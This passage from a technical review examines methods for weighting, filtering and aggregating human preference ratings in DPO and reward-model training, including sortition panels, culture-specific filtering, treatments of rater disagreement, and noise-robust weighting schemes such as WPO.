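For any fixed model, the Hard loss averaged over the lottery's possible panels equals the Soft loss. Rater i is on the panel with probability πᵢ and adds Lᵢ/k to the Hard loss when chosen, so they add πᵢLᵢ/k on average. Summing over all raters gives the Soft loss. Because every panel has exactly k members, the probabilities πᵢ sum to k, so the weights πᵢ/k sum to 1 and the Soft loss is a weighted average.

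On statistical grounds, the Soft Panel should do better. In the example with 100 volunteers, each non-graduate gets four times the weight of a graduate, so the two groups have equal total weight. Unequal weights reduce precision, but by a standard formula from survey statistics, the 100 weighted volunteers give the same precision as 64 unweighted ones, while a Hard Panel drawn from the same pool has ten members.

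### Results on PRISM

The researchers set quotas to match American adults on seven attributes, including religion, and drew a panel of 145 people from PRISM. They used DPO with β = 0.1 to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained one model on all of PRISM without weighting ("Full") and another on PRISM's American census sample. They started from base models, which have had no instruction tuning, so earlier alignment work would not affect the comparison. Each run had 3,538 training steps, enough for two passes through the full dataset.

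They judged the models against a constitution of 75 clauses that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, then, as the judge model, ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, in a new random order each time. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter models. The last column is the number of the other four models that each one beat in an average ranking. The number of passes follows from the size of each dataset.

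| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes | Others beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| American census sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | about 2 | 2.01 |
| Full, no weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In pairwise comparisons, the Soft Panel model beat the Full model 52.0% of the time. The Hard Panel model beat the Full model 61.8% of the time and the census-sample model 57.6% of the time. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes. The Soft Panel's lead over the Full model grew with size, as did the Hard Panel's lead over the census-sample model.

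The Soft Panel's gain is small. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 50.6% to 53.4%, and the longer of two answers won 53.7% of all comparisons, a bigger edge than the weighting produced. Demographic weights may not account for all of the gain. The Full run counts every pair equally, so people who had longer conversations have more influence. The Soft Panel removes that advantage by averaging each rater's pairs before it applies the weights. A run with the averaging but no demographic weights would separate the two effects, but none of the five models was trained that way.

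The gain may have been small partly because the software divided by the total weight within each small batch of pairs, which mutes the weights somewhat and pushes the Soft Panel towards the Full run. The weight would cancel out completely in a batch of one, but batches here had about 32 pairs, so the distortion was probably mild. PRISM's answers are a more basic limit. Movva and colleagues found that they differ little in substance, so they give raters few chances to disagree about values, which limits the effect of changing the raters. Fading is an unlikely cause, since two passes are few enough for the weights to keep most of their effect.

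### Why the Hard Panel won by so much

The proof compares the losses of a fixed model, but training produces a different model for each panel, and these need not resemble the Soft Panel's model. Suppose the weighted pool splits evenly between answers A and B. With a neutral reference model, the ideal Soft model gives each answer half the time. But about one in twenty random panels of 145 people will split 58 to 42 or more unevenly, either way. At β = 0.1, a 58/42 split leads the ideal model to favor the majority's answer by about 25 to 1. Another panel could produce a model that favors the other answer just as strongly.

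A perfectly trained Soft model would have the lowest Soft loss, so no Hard model could beat it on the objective they share. The Hard Panel's lead must therefore come from something the objective leaves out or from imperfect training.

Repetition is a plausible explanation, since equal training steps meant very unequal numbers of passes over the data. In the table, the models trained with more passes over fewer pairs did better. The starting models had no instruction tuning, so they were partly learning from PRISM how to answer a question at all. Twenty passes over a small dataset might teach that more thoroughly than two passes over a large one, whoever the raters were.

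The parameters of the two models trained on small datasets had moved further from their starting values. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers retrained those models with fewer steps until the distances matched. The models still ranked in the same order, and the Hard Panel's lead over the Full model, in average number of models beaten, shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50.

That makes distance an unlikely explanation, but repetition is still a possible one, because the shorter run went through the Hard Panel's pairs about 12 times. The result does suggest that repetition isn't the only cause, since the Hard Panel model still scored 2.44 after 12 passes, while the census-sample model had scored 2.12 after the same number in the first round.

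Chance in who was drawn for the panel could explain some of the rest. The main comparison used a single panel, and its confidence intervals cover variation in the questions and rankings but not in who was drawn. That variation may matter, because when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 PRISM participants at random and ranked the 21 models by their ratings, the results were so noisy that the top ten models were hard to tell apart. The three model sizes also seem to have shared one panel. If so, their agreement is little evidence that other panels would give the same result. A better test would train models on several drawn panels and on several groups of 145 raters picked without quotas.

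The panel's membership makes a purely demographic explanation even harder to support. Only 56 of its 145 members came from the American part of PRISM, and 27 came from the British part. The researchers let people from other countries fill the American quotas because this gave them more candidates. If resemblance to Americans mattered most, the all-American census sample should have had an advantage on a constitution that Americans wrote.

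The researchers suggest that LEXIMIN helped by giving people with rare combinations of traits a fair chance of inclusion. That could help over many draws, but it doesn't guarantee that this panel included any such person. The Hard Panel run also averaged each rater's pairs, which the census-sample run apparently did not.

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* also tests other panel sizes, other weighting functions and a second dataset, and describes the correction as "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel did best on PRISM, but the Soft Panel was more competitive where filtering would discard a lot of higher-quality data.

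### Selecting judgments instead of people

Sortition weights people and then accepts all their judgments. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) also begin with a demographic trait, the rater's country, but then choose among that country's judgments. They used PRISM to train separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and Britain, which they treat as the majority.

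Their method relies on an existing "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. For each pair, let p be the probability that this model gives to the answer the rater chose. A filter keeps the pair only if p is below a threshold, and the remaining pairs get the weight

w = min[p/(1 − p), 1]

in the default setting. With a threshold of 0.5, only pairs on which the global model would have picked the other answer survive. A pair with p = 0.4 has a weight of 0.67, and one with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.11.

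The two steps have opposite effects. The filter removes preferences the country shares with everyone else, while the weight reduces the influence of its sharpest disagreements because these are assumed to be more likely to be errors. Some clearly are, including one of the most extreme, which involved an answer about slicing a cheesecake that ended in stray program code.

Used by itself, the filter made a small reward model worse than guessing. The model predicted 46.9% of held-out raters' choices, averaged over the seven countries, compared with 62.1% when it was fine-tuned on all of a country's pairs. Every pair the filter kept was one the model had got wrong, so training taught it to reverse its judgments, including the many that were right. Its accuracy did rise from 27.4% to 63.0% on the test pairs where raters contradicted the global model. But a model trained only on the choices that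 set a group apart predicts its members' choices poorly overall.

Adding the weights to the filter raised overall accuracy to 62.7%, and tuning raised it to 63.4%. The tuned version uses a threshold of 0.7, which keeps 58% of the pairs, compared with 41% at 0.5. The global model mildly agrees with the rater on the added pairs, which make up about three in ten of those retained. These agreements also carry full weight, while disagreements carry less. So the best version of the method depends more on shared preferences than one would expect from its rationale.

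Oh and colleagues included the kind of control that would have helped with the Hard Panel. When they kept the same number of pairs at random and applied the same weights, they got 60.3%, against 63.7% with the filter. The gain therefore came from which pairs they kept, not just from having fewer.

The gain over ordinary fine-tuning is less certain. Oh and colleagues describe a split of PRISM into training and test raters but no third group for tuning, so the tuned figures may be too high. With Tülu 3, a much larger reward model, ordinary fine-tuning reached 62.9%, weighting alone 63.0% and the tuned combination 61.8%. These figures measure how well a reward model predicts ratings, not what a language model trained with it would say.

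### Demographics as a proxy for values

An objection to both methods is that they use easily recorded traits as a proxy for values, and people who share those traits often don't share values. Most of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues measured was among people in the same country, and a quota on nationality or age does not balance it. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one culture can hide its minorities.

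In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, religion and ethnicity predicted the subjects people raised. They found that 11% of the associations were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance, so identity matters somewhat for what people talk about. Preferences between models varied by both group and individual, but some of the group differences rest on few people. For example, one model fell seven places in the ranking among participants from Asia, but there were only 60 of them.

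Weights can make this problem worse. PRISM has five Hindu participants. If a quota required one on the panel, each would have a one in five chance of a seat, so the Soft Panel would give each about twice the average influence. The panel would meet its quota, but five English-speaking internet users would represent all Hindus.

A simulation by Kirk and colleagues gives a clearer reason to care about a panel's composition. They had groups of 100 people choose the model they rated highest on average, then measured how well that model suited others. Groups of white Americans appeared to choose slightly better for the American population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse for people who were not white. A representative panel may therefore do little for average satisfaction but still matter a good deal for which people get a model that suits them poorly.

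The sortition researchers accept that quotas are imperfect proxies for values and that a panel may miss viewpoints that the recorded traits don't capture. They reply that developers who build a system for a particular public can at least make the mix of raters "explicit, auditable". This is a good argument against recruiting whoever is available, which also gives groups unequal weight but does so by accident. It doesn't settle which traits should have quotas.

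Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid that choice by learning several reward functions from the disagreements in the data, without rater identities or predefined groups. Each function then yields its own trained model. The method can preserve a division of opinion that cuts across every demographic category. But the data won't include the disagreements of a group missing from the rater pool, so recruiting a broad set of raters is still necessary.

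Panels of raters also lack the deliberation of citizens' assemblies, whose members hear evidence and argue before they decide. PRISM's participants rated answers alone, and Kirk and colleagues note that group deliberation might lead to different outcomes. Demographic weights can correct a majority's share of the ratings, but they do not stop DPO, which trains a single model on those ratings, from exaggerating that majority in the model's answers.

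## Keeping or discarding disagreement: an experiment with US and German raters

Weighting a panel determines whose ratings count, but people on the same panel can still disagree about the same answer. Developers usually resolve such disagreements before training, often by majority vote. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared five ways of handling them on one set of ratings. Models trained on every individual rating became much less toxic than models trained on majority votes, and models trained only on unanimous ratings hardly changed. The five versions of the data also differed in size, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from keeping disagreement.

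### The ratings

Ali and colleagues took prompts about gender, many of them hostile, from existing collections of test questions. An open model without safety training answered them, sometimes with an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. The researchers selected 1,761 of these answers and recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, 5,475 for each quality, and about three people rated each answer.

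The raters disagreed about 85% of the time, but this figure counts any difference on the scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, is a better measure. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the demographic groups that the researchers compared. Careless raters probably explain only part of the disagreement, because the researchers had already removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving uniform ratings.

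Participants rated answers one at a time, so the researchers built the DPO pairs from separately rated answers to the same prompt, marking the one with the better rating as chosen. Nearly all of these pairs must combine ratings from different people, because each participant saw only five answers drawn at random from more than 1,700. Even if every prompt had five answers in the pool, only about 2% of participants would have seen two answers to the same prompt. The preference in a pair may therefore reflect only that a lenient person rated one answer and a strict person rated the other.

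### Five treatments of disagreement

The researchers trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all modified to refuse less. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of their answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the change in toxicity after training, pooled over all seven models. The label counts are calculated from the size of the dataset, and the count for full consensus is approximate.

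| Treatment | What enters training | Toxicity labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rating separately | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded to the nearest category | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Single rating | One rater's judgment | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only answers that all raters rated alike | about 260 | −0.039 |

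Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, and that majority voting and consensus suppress minority perspectives. Keeping all ratings did reduce toxicity by 53% more than majority voting. But averaging (second row of the table) did almost as well as keeping all ratings, which doesn't fit this explanation well, because averaging also erases disagreement. An answer that one person rates 1 and another rates 5 gets the same label as an answer that both rate 3.

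A simpler explanation is that averaging gives a more accurate estimate of what raters think overall, while majority voting discards much of the information when three people choose among five options. If they choose "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", there is no majority, so the rule picks one of the three at random. It also picks at random when only two people rated an answer and their ratings differ. This would explain why majority voting was barely better than using a single rating.

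Some of the reduction in toxicity didn't depend on toxicity ratings. When the researchers trained the models on ratings of emotional awareness instead, toxicity fell by about 0.146, as much as when they trained them on a single toxicity rating per answer. The starting models had lost much of their safety training, so many kinds of preference for kinder answers might have made them less toxic.

Lower toxicity is also weak evidence of whose views a model expresses. If a minority of raters found a blunt answer harmless, a model that reflected their view might well score worse on this test.

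### Was the amount of data equal?

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many preference pairs each version of the data contains, or any attempt to equalize the numbers. The supplement says that the consensus rule "results in fewer examples". The rule removes about 85% of the answers, and the loss of pairs could be much greater, because a pair needs two labelled answers. If both had to be unanimous, and unanimity on one were independent of unanimity on the other, about 2% of the possible pairs would remain. The poor result for full consensus may therefore have little to do with the loss of disagreement.

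Comparing all ratings with majority voting has a similar problem, since keeping all ratings gives three times as many labels. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both give each answer one label, although the number of tied answers, which yield no pair, may still differ.

In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control on a different task. They used DPO to train GPT-4o to recognize sexist posts, each labelled by six people. The majority's label served as the chosen answer and the opposite label as the rejected one. They measured performance with F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

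| Training pairs | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.724 |
| All | 5,536 | 0.821 |
| Half, ranked mainly by agreement | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Half, picked at random | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| A tenth, mostly unanimous | 554 | 0.800 |
| Only posts with a three-to-three split | 665 | 0.653 |

The difference between the two halves is within the range of chance, so favouring agreement had no clear effect when the training sets were the same size. Training only on evenly split posts made the model worse than no training. This isn't surprising, since the chosen label in those pairs had no more support than the rejected one. The correct answers in this test also came from majority votes, so a model could not score higher by representing a minority.

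Experiments with ordinary classifiers also suggest that keeping disagreement has a smaller effect than the results from Ali and colleagues imply. One common method trains on soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each option. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), soft labels raised accuracy on posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive speech from 0.595 to 0.605, which could be chance. Whether trained on soft labels or majority labels, the model matched the majority on about 70% of disputed posts. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in several Arabic dialects, compared majority labels with soft labels and with individual raters' labels. The alternatives changed which comments the models classified correctly according to the raters, but none of 16 comparisons showed a clear change in overall performance.

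### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues did equalize the number of ratings when they compared demographic groups. They had found that groups used the rating scales somewhat differently. They report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure is a difference in odds. If 40% of women called an answer toxic, that difference would mean about 35% of men did. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a better rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

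They then trained separate models on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini judged emotional awareness as either present or absent in each answer. On this measure, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings, which is about five more emotionally aware answers in a hundred. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings.

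These differences are small, though unlikely to be due to chance according to the researchers' tests. On toxicity, the gap between models trained on men's and women's ratings is less than half the gap between keeping all ratings and taking majority votes. One comparison also used little data, because the study had 138 Black participants, who could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The researchers matched the White group to that number.

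The score reflects GPT-4o-mini's idea of emotional awareness, which may be closer to that of liberal or White raters, so it does not show that some groups are better at teaching emotional awareness. Conservative judges might have preferred the model trained on conservative ratings. Higher marks from one group could not alone explain the result, because DPO uses only the order of two answers, and adding a point to every rating would leave all the pairs unchanged. The groups must have ordered some answers differently, or differed in how consistent their ratings were.

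### Finer and coarser scales

The researchers also converted the five-point toxicity ratings to a three-point scale and to a binary one without the neutral ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, so the reduction was about 22% larger with the five-point scale than with the binary one. Ali and colleagues see this as evidence that coarse scales lose information about preferences.

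Since DPO ignores how far apart two ratings are, the finer scale must have helped by changing the pairs. An answer rated "disagree" for toxicity and one rated "strongly disagree" make a usable pair on the five-point scale but tie on the others. The gain may again come from having more pairs. That is still a practical reason to prefer finer scales, because the extra pairs require no more work from raters. But nobody in the study used a coarser scale, and people might answer differently with only two options.

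### Why raters disagree

The raters in this study disagreed about deliberately provocative material, but in ordinary preference data many disagreements have little to do with values. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared or scored the same answers. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, under a definition that ignores pairs with only slight preferences. The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair.

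| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Answering versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
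| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error. Assigning causes requires judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same samples. Even the row for errors is ambiguous, because it covers mistakes in the answers, which one rater may miss and another may notice but consider unimportant.

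The table also shows that legitimate disagreements aren't always about values. Someone who wants a shorter answer about necklaces has a real preference, but hardly a moral or political one. Disagreements over refusals are closer to what people usually mean by values, and they were common in MultiPref but rare in HelpSteer2. Keeping all disagreement would therefore preserve a lot of variation in taste and a smaller amount of variation in values.

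Standard reward models do not detect these divided pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict averaged ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers. The average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. It was 1.22 when raters disagreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, nearly as large as when they agreed.

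Training on every rater's label did not solve this. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, it lowered the average probability that a Bradley-Terry reward model gave to its preferred answer from 0.79 to 0.67. But the model was no better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.438 compared with 0.458 for majority labels, where 0.5 is guessing. A model that gives each answer a single score can represent uncertainty only by giving two answers close scores, which could mean either that everyone is indifferent or that people strongly disagree.

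The researchers' alternative gives each answer a mean score and a variance, so an answer that some people love and others hate can have a middling mean and a large variance. A difference of less than 0.5 between two answers' scores counted as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. They then trained the model to match its predicted share of each response to the raters' actual responses. On MultiPref, this raised the score for detecting divided pairs to 0.615, which is better than guessing but too low to identify them reliably. Accuracy in predicting raters' choices did not fall.

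### The case for discounting minority labels

Some minority labels are mistakes, and training on them harms the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in image generators in *When Preferences Diverge*. They give the example of a rater who preferred a picture that was clearly worse and matched its prompt less well. To measure the harm, they reversed a random share of the labels in Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of image comparisons, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the altered data with a version of DPO for images.

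Their remedy, Minority-Aware Adaptive DPO, lowers the weight of pairs whose labels look suspicious to the model being trained. Let ℓ be how much more this model favours the chosen image over the rejected one than the reference model does. The method computes ℓ with the current model and with running averages of its earlier versions, then combines two quantities:

c = 1 − average of σ(ρℓ)

s = variance of ℓ across the versions

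weight = 1 / (1 + k·s·c)

c is high when the model disagrees with the label, s is high when the model's judgment keeps changing, and ρ and k are constants. With k = 10, the setting for this model, a pair with s·c = 0.1 gets half its normal weight. The method also adds an adjustable margin to the DPO loss, but this accounts for little of the gain. The following scores come from ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences between images. The untrained model scored −0.15.

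| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Minority-Aware Adaptive DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

With 30% of labels reversed, the weighted method still did better than ordinary DPO on the original data. With the larger SDXL model and the original labels, the gain was much smaller, from 0.87 to 0.95. Even so, these results are good evidence that lower weights can protect training against random mistakes, which many preference datasets contain.

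The evidence doesn't cover differences in taste or values. Zhang, Liu and colleagues include "valid but niche preferences" among the minority labels their method suppresses. In one of their examples, 18 of 25 people preferred one picture and seven preferred the other, which is little reason to think the seven were careless. The weight formula cannot distinguish these seven from people who clicked the wrong button. The automatic scorers were also trained on human preferences, so they are likely to score a model higher for following the majority. People with minority tastes did not judge the results.

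If the scores from every version of the model contradict a label by exactly the same amount, however large, the variance is zero and the pair keeps its full weight. The method therefore reduces a pair's weight most when the scores contradict its label by an amount that varies widely between versions.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that noisy labels in text data are mainly errors, because the criteria for text are relatively simple, such as length or accuracy. But in *Diverging Preferences*, length was the most common cause of disagreement, and people who want different lengths are not making mistakes. A developer who applied the method to language models would risk removing legitimate preferences as noise.

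### Telling error from a difference in values

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, define an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a technical fault. Legitimate variation comes from real ambiguity or differences between people, and it can't be distinguished from error using the labels alone.

Asking the same raters again would help distinguish mistakes from real disagreement. Suppose 30 of 100 raters choose B over A. If everyone really prefers A but clicks the wrong answer 30% of the time, 42% of raters should contradict themselves on a second attempt (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If the 30 really prefer B, almost everyone should repeat their choice. Ali and colleagues did not collect repeat ratings, so their data cannot separate these two cases for any particular answer.

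Having raters repeat a judgment catches random slips but not stable misunderstandings, since a rater who misreads the instructions will probably misread them twice. For stable misunderstandings, it makes sense to ask for reasons, or to correct the misunderstanding and see whether the rater's choice changes. Someone who preferred an answer because of a false claim may switch after learning it is false, while someone who objects to the answer's moral position probably won't. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank report that raters' explanations help, but that reliably separating error from legitimate variation remains difficult.

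Random mistakes should not correlate with a rater's gender or politics, so the group differences that Ali and colleagues found suggest that some of the disagreement is systematic. Developers can also look for raters who repeatedly side with each other against the majority, whatever their demographics. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped raters by such agreement and found that models trained to predict each group's labels did better than a model trained on majority votes. A shared pattern doesn't prove shared values, though, because people can also share a misconception or a habit of choosing the longer answer.

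Expert raters are only a limited check on crowdworkers. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports a disagreement rate between the two groups of 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the counting method, although both groups ranked the six models identically. Experts should be better at spotting false statements, but their disagreement with crowdworkers on a question of values does not show that the crowdworkers are wrong.

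All these checks need several labels for the same answers, or at least a record of who gave each label, and most preference datasets provide neither. HelpSteer2 originally contained only combined scores and left out the most disputed samples. Its creators later released the individual ratings, which made the analysis in *Diverging Preferences* possible.

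## Weights and filters computed by models: WPO and Skywork-Reward-V2

When a dataset has one label per pair and no record of who gave it, developers who want to weight or filter the pairs have little information to use besides the text. They often score the pairs with a model, which may be the one in training, a smaller one, or a reward model built for the purpose. Scoring a pair takes very little compute, so this works for datasets with millions of pairs. But the weights and filters then depend on what the scoring model has already learned.

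### How WPO sets its weights

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) designed Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), an early method of this kind, to correct a mismatch between the training data and the model being trained. Developers often use pairs of answers written by other models because ready-made data is cheap. DPO gives all these pairs the same weight, even if the model in training would never write anything like either answer. Zhou and colleagues argue that such pairs teach the model less about the answers it does give.

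Their weights come from a thought experiment. Draw a prompt at random, have the current model write two answers, and keep them only if the dataset happens to contain that pair with a label. Over endless repetitions, each labelled pair would turn up in proportion to the probability of its chosen answer multiplied by the probability of its rejected one. Weighting the existing pairs by this product has the same effect without generating any text:

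loss = −(1/N) Σ w(chosen) · w(rejected) · ln σ(d)

Taken literally, w would be the probability of the whole answer, which is minute for any long text. Zhou and colleagues therefore average over the answer's tokens, the words and word fragments from which a model builds text:

w(y) = exp[(1/T) Σ ln(pₜ/sₜ)]

T is the number of tokens in the answer, pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the token at position t, and sₜ is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens there, which equals the average probability of a token sampled from the model. If the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, sₜ is 0.54, and pₜ/sₜ is 1.30 for the most likely word and 0.19 for the least likely. Without the division by sₜ, an answer to an open-ended prompt could get a low weight even if the model had written it, just because many continuations were plausible.

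Suppose the model wrote both answers in one pair. Each answer then has a weight of about 1, and so does the pair. Another model wrote both answers in a second pair, in an unfamiliar style, and the typical ratio pₜ/sₜ in each is 0.5. Each of these answers has a weight of 0.5 and their pair has a weight of 0.25, so the first pair counts about four times as much. If the answers were 100 tokens long and WPO multiplied the ratios instead of averaging them, the second pair's weight would be about 10⁻⁶⁰, which would effectively remove it.

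WPO recomputes the weights throughout training but treats them as constants at each step. Otherwise the model could lower the loss simply by making the answers less probable.

### What WPO gained

Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4-turbo's answers, with a correction for length. They trained on about 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from other models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 28.2% of comparisons after DPO and 33.8% after WPO. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model won 20.6% after DPO and 24.4% after WPO. These are averages over five runs, and the gains are much larger than the variation between runs. Without the division by sₜ, WPO reached only 22.0% on the Mistral model.

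If the mismatch explains the gain, the gain should shrink when the training data includes the model's own answers. Llama's gain did shrink, to 1.6 points, but Mistral's rose slightly, to 4.1 points.

Weighting pairs only by the rejected answer did about as well as full WPO, while weighting them only by the chosen answer usually did worse than ordinary DPO. The weighting seems to help most when the model learns to avoid things it would otherwise say.

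### Would such weights protect a model's existing views?

WPO gives less weight to answers the model is unlikely to give, which might make the model's current positions harder to correct. Zhou and colleagues did not test this. Their preference data, UltraFeedback, mainly covers helpfulness, truthfulness and following instructions, and their benchmarks measure general quality, so any effect on values is inferred from the formula.

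WPO multiplies the weights of the two answers in a pair, so the pair has the same weight whichever answer the rater chose. If 70 of 100 raters choose A and 30 choose B, all the votes shrink by the same factor and the split stays at 70 to 30. The formula therefore suggests that bias comes from differences in weight between pairs. If a model rarely writes religious answers, a pair with one secular and one religious answer counts for less than a pair with two secular ones. This hardly matters when raters choose the secular answer, which the model would give anyway. When they choose the religious one, the lower weight slows the model's shift toward religious answers.

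Averaging over tokens makes the discount even smaller. Suppose a religious answer has 200 tokens, of which ten carry the religious content and have a ratio pₜ/sₜ of one twentieth, while the rest have a ratio of 1. The answer's weight is (1/20)^(10/200), or 0.86. An answer that expresses an ordinary opinion in an unfamiliar style, with a typical ratio of 0.5, has a weight of 0.5. WPO therefore probably discounts unfamiliar wording much more than unfamiliar positions.

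Weighting only by the rejected answer would give more weight to votes for the position the model rarely takes. Suppose the model often gives answer A, with a weight of 1, and rarely gives B, with a weight of 0.86. A vote for A rejects B, so it counts as 0.86, while a vote for B rejects A, so it counts as 1. At the start of training, 70 votes for A and 30 for B would count as about 60 to 30. A developer worried about entrenching a model's views could use this version, and the benchmarks suggest the model would lose little quality.

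Weights that depend on whether the model agrees with the label protect existing views more directly. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, propose such a method for catching wrong labels. They give each label a weight w between 0 and 1 and model its probability as

P(label) = ½ + (w − ½)·m

where m runs from −1, if the model in training firmly contradicts the label, to 1, if it firmly agrees. A w of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a w of ½ makes the label uninformative, and a w of 0 reverses it. The method keeps w at exactly 1 for every label that the model agrees with or contradicts only mildly, and lowers it as the contradiction grows.

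Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a reversed label can be detected from one vote. If the true score gap between two answers is known and a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best possible test for reversal is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)). This is 30% when raters split 70 to 30 and 5% when they split 95 to 5. Using a model to overrule a rater is therefore least justified on questions where raters are closely divided.

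In their language-model test, they reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of UltraFeedback labels at random and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared the results with a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels. As the share of reversed labels grew, DPO's win rate against that model fell from 45.9% to 34.5%, while the weighted method's stayed between 53.4% and 55.1%. The method flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others, so at best half of the labels it flagged were reversed ones. The rest may have included genuine mistakes in UltraFeedback and sound judgments that the model happened to contradict. As with Minority-Aware Adaptive DPO, a test with random reversals cannot show how the method treats raters who consistently disagree with the model.

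### Other numbers that can set a weight

Some methods weight preference pairs using the reward gap, the difference between the scores of the two answers. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) explains why with an example of two pairs. The model gives the better option a probability of 50% in the first pair and 8% in the second, so ordinary preference training pushes harder on the second, even if its two options are almost equally good. Weighting each pair by a function of the reward gap corrects this. In combinatorial problems, the problem itself defines the reward. For language, a reward model usually has to supply the gap, and *Diverging Preferences* found that these gaps were somewhat smaller on pairs that divided raters. Weighting by the gap would then favour pairs on which people agree.

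Weights can also come from a weak model's confidence. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small reward model on 30% of a dataset's human labels and used it to label the rest. If the small model gives its preferred answer a probability p, the pair's weight is 2(p − 0.5). A pair with p at 50% therefore has a weight of 0, and a pair with p at 95% has a weight of 0.9.

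The win rate is how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answers above those of the same model before preference training. On HH-RLHF, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way had a win rate of 75.2%, compared with 72.7% when it trained on all the human labels. A smaller OPT model did better with all the human labels, at 71.9% compared with 69.9%. Each figure comes from a single run.

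Weighting also beat filters that kept only the 30% or 40% of pairs with the highest confidence. With the Qwen models on the helpfulness part of the data, weighting scored 70.8% and the better filter 60.2%. The best cut-off differed between datasets, and a strict cut-off left too little data.

The model that replaces the human raters has only half a billion parameters, but it matched about 63% of the human labels it had not seen, which is about as often as HH-RLHF's raters agree with each other. Its labels are also consistent, which probably cancels out some random error. However, the small model is likely to have low confidence on pairs that divide people, and low-confidence pairs get the lowest weights. A minority's labels on the remaining data are not used, because the small model's choices replace them.

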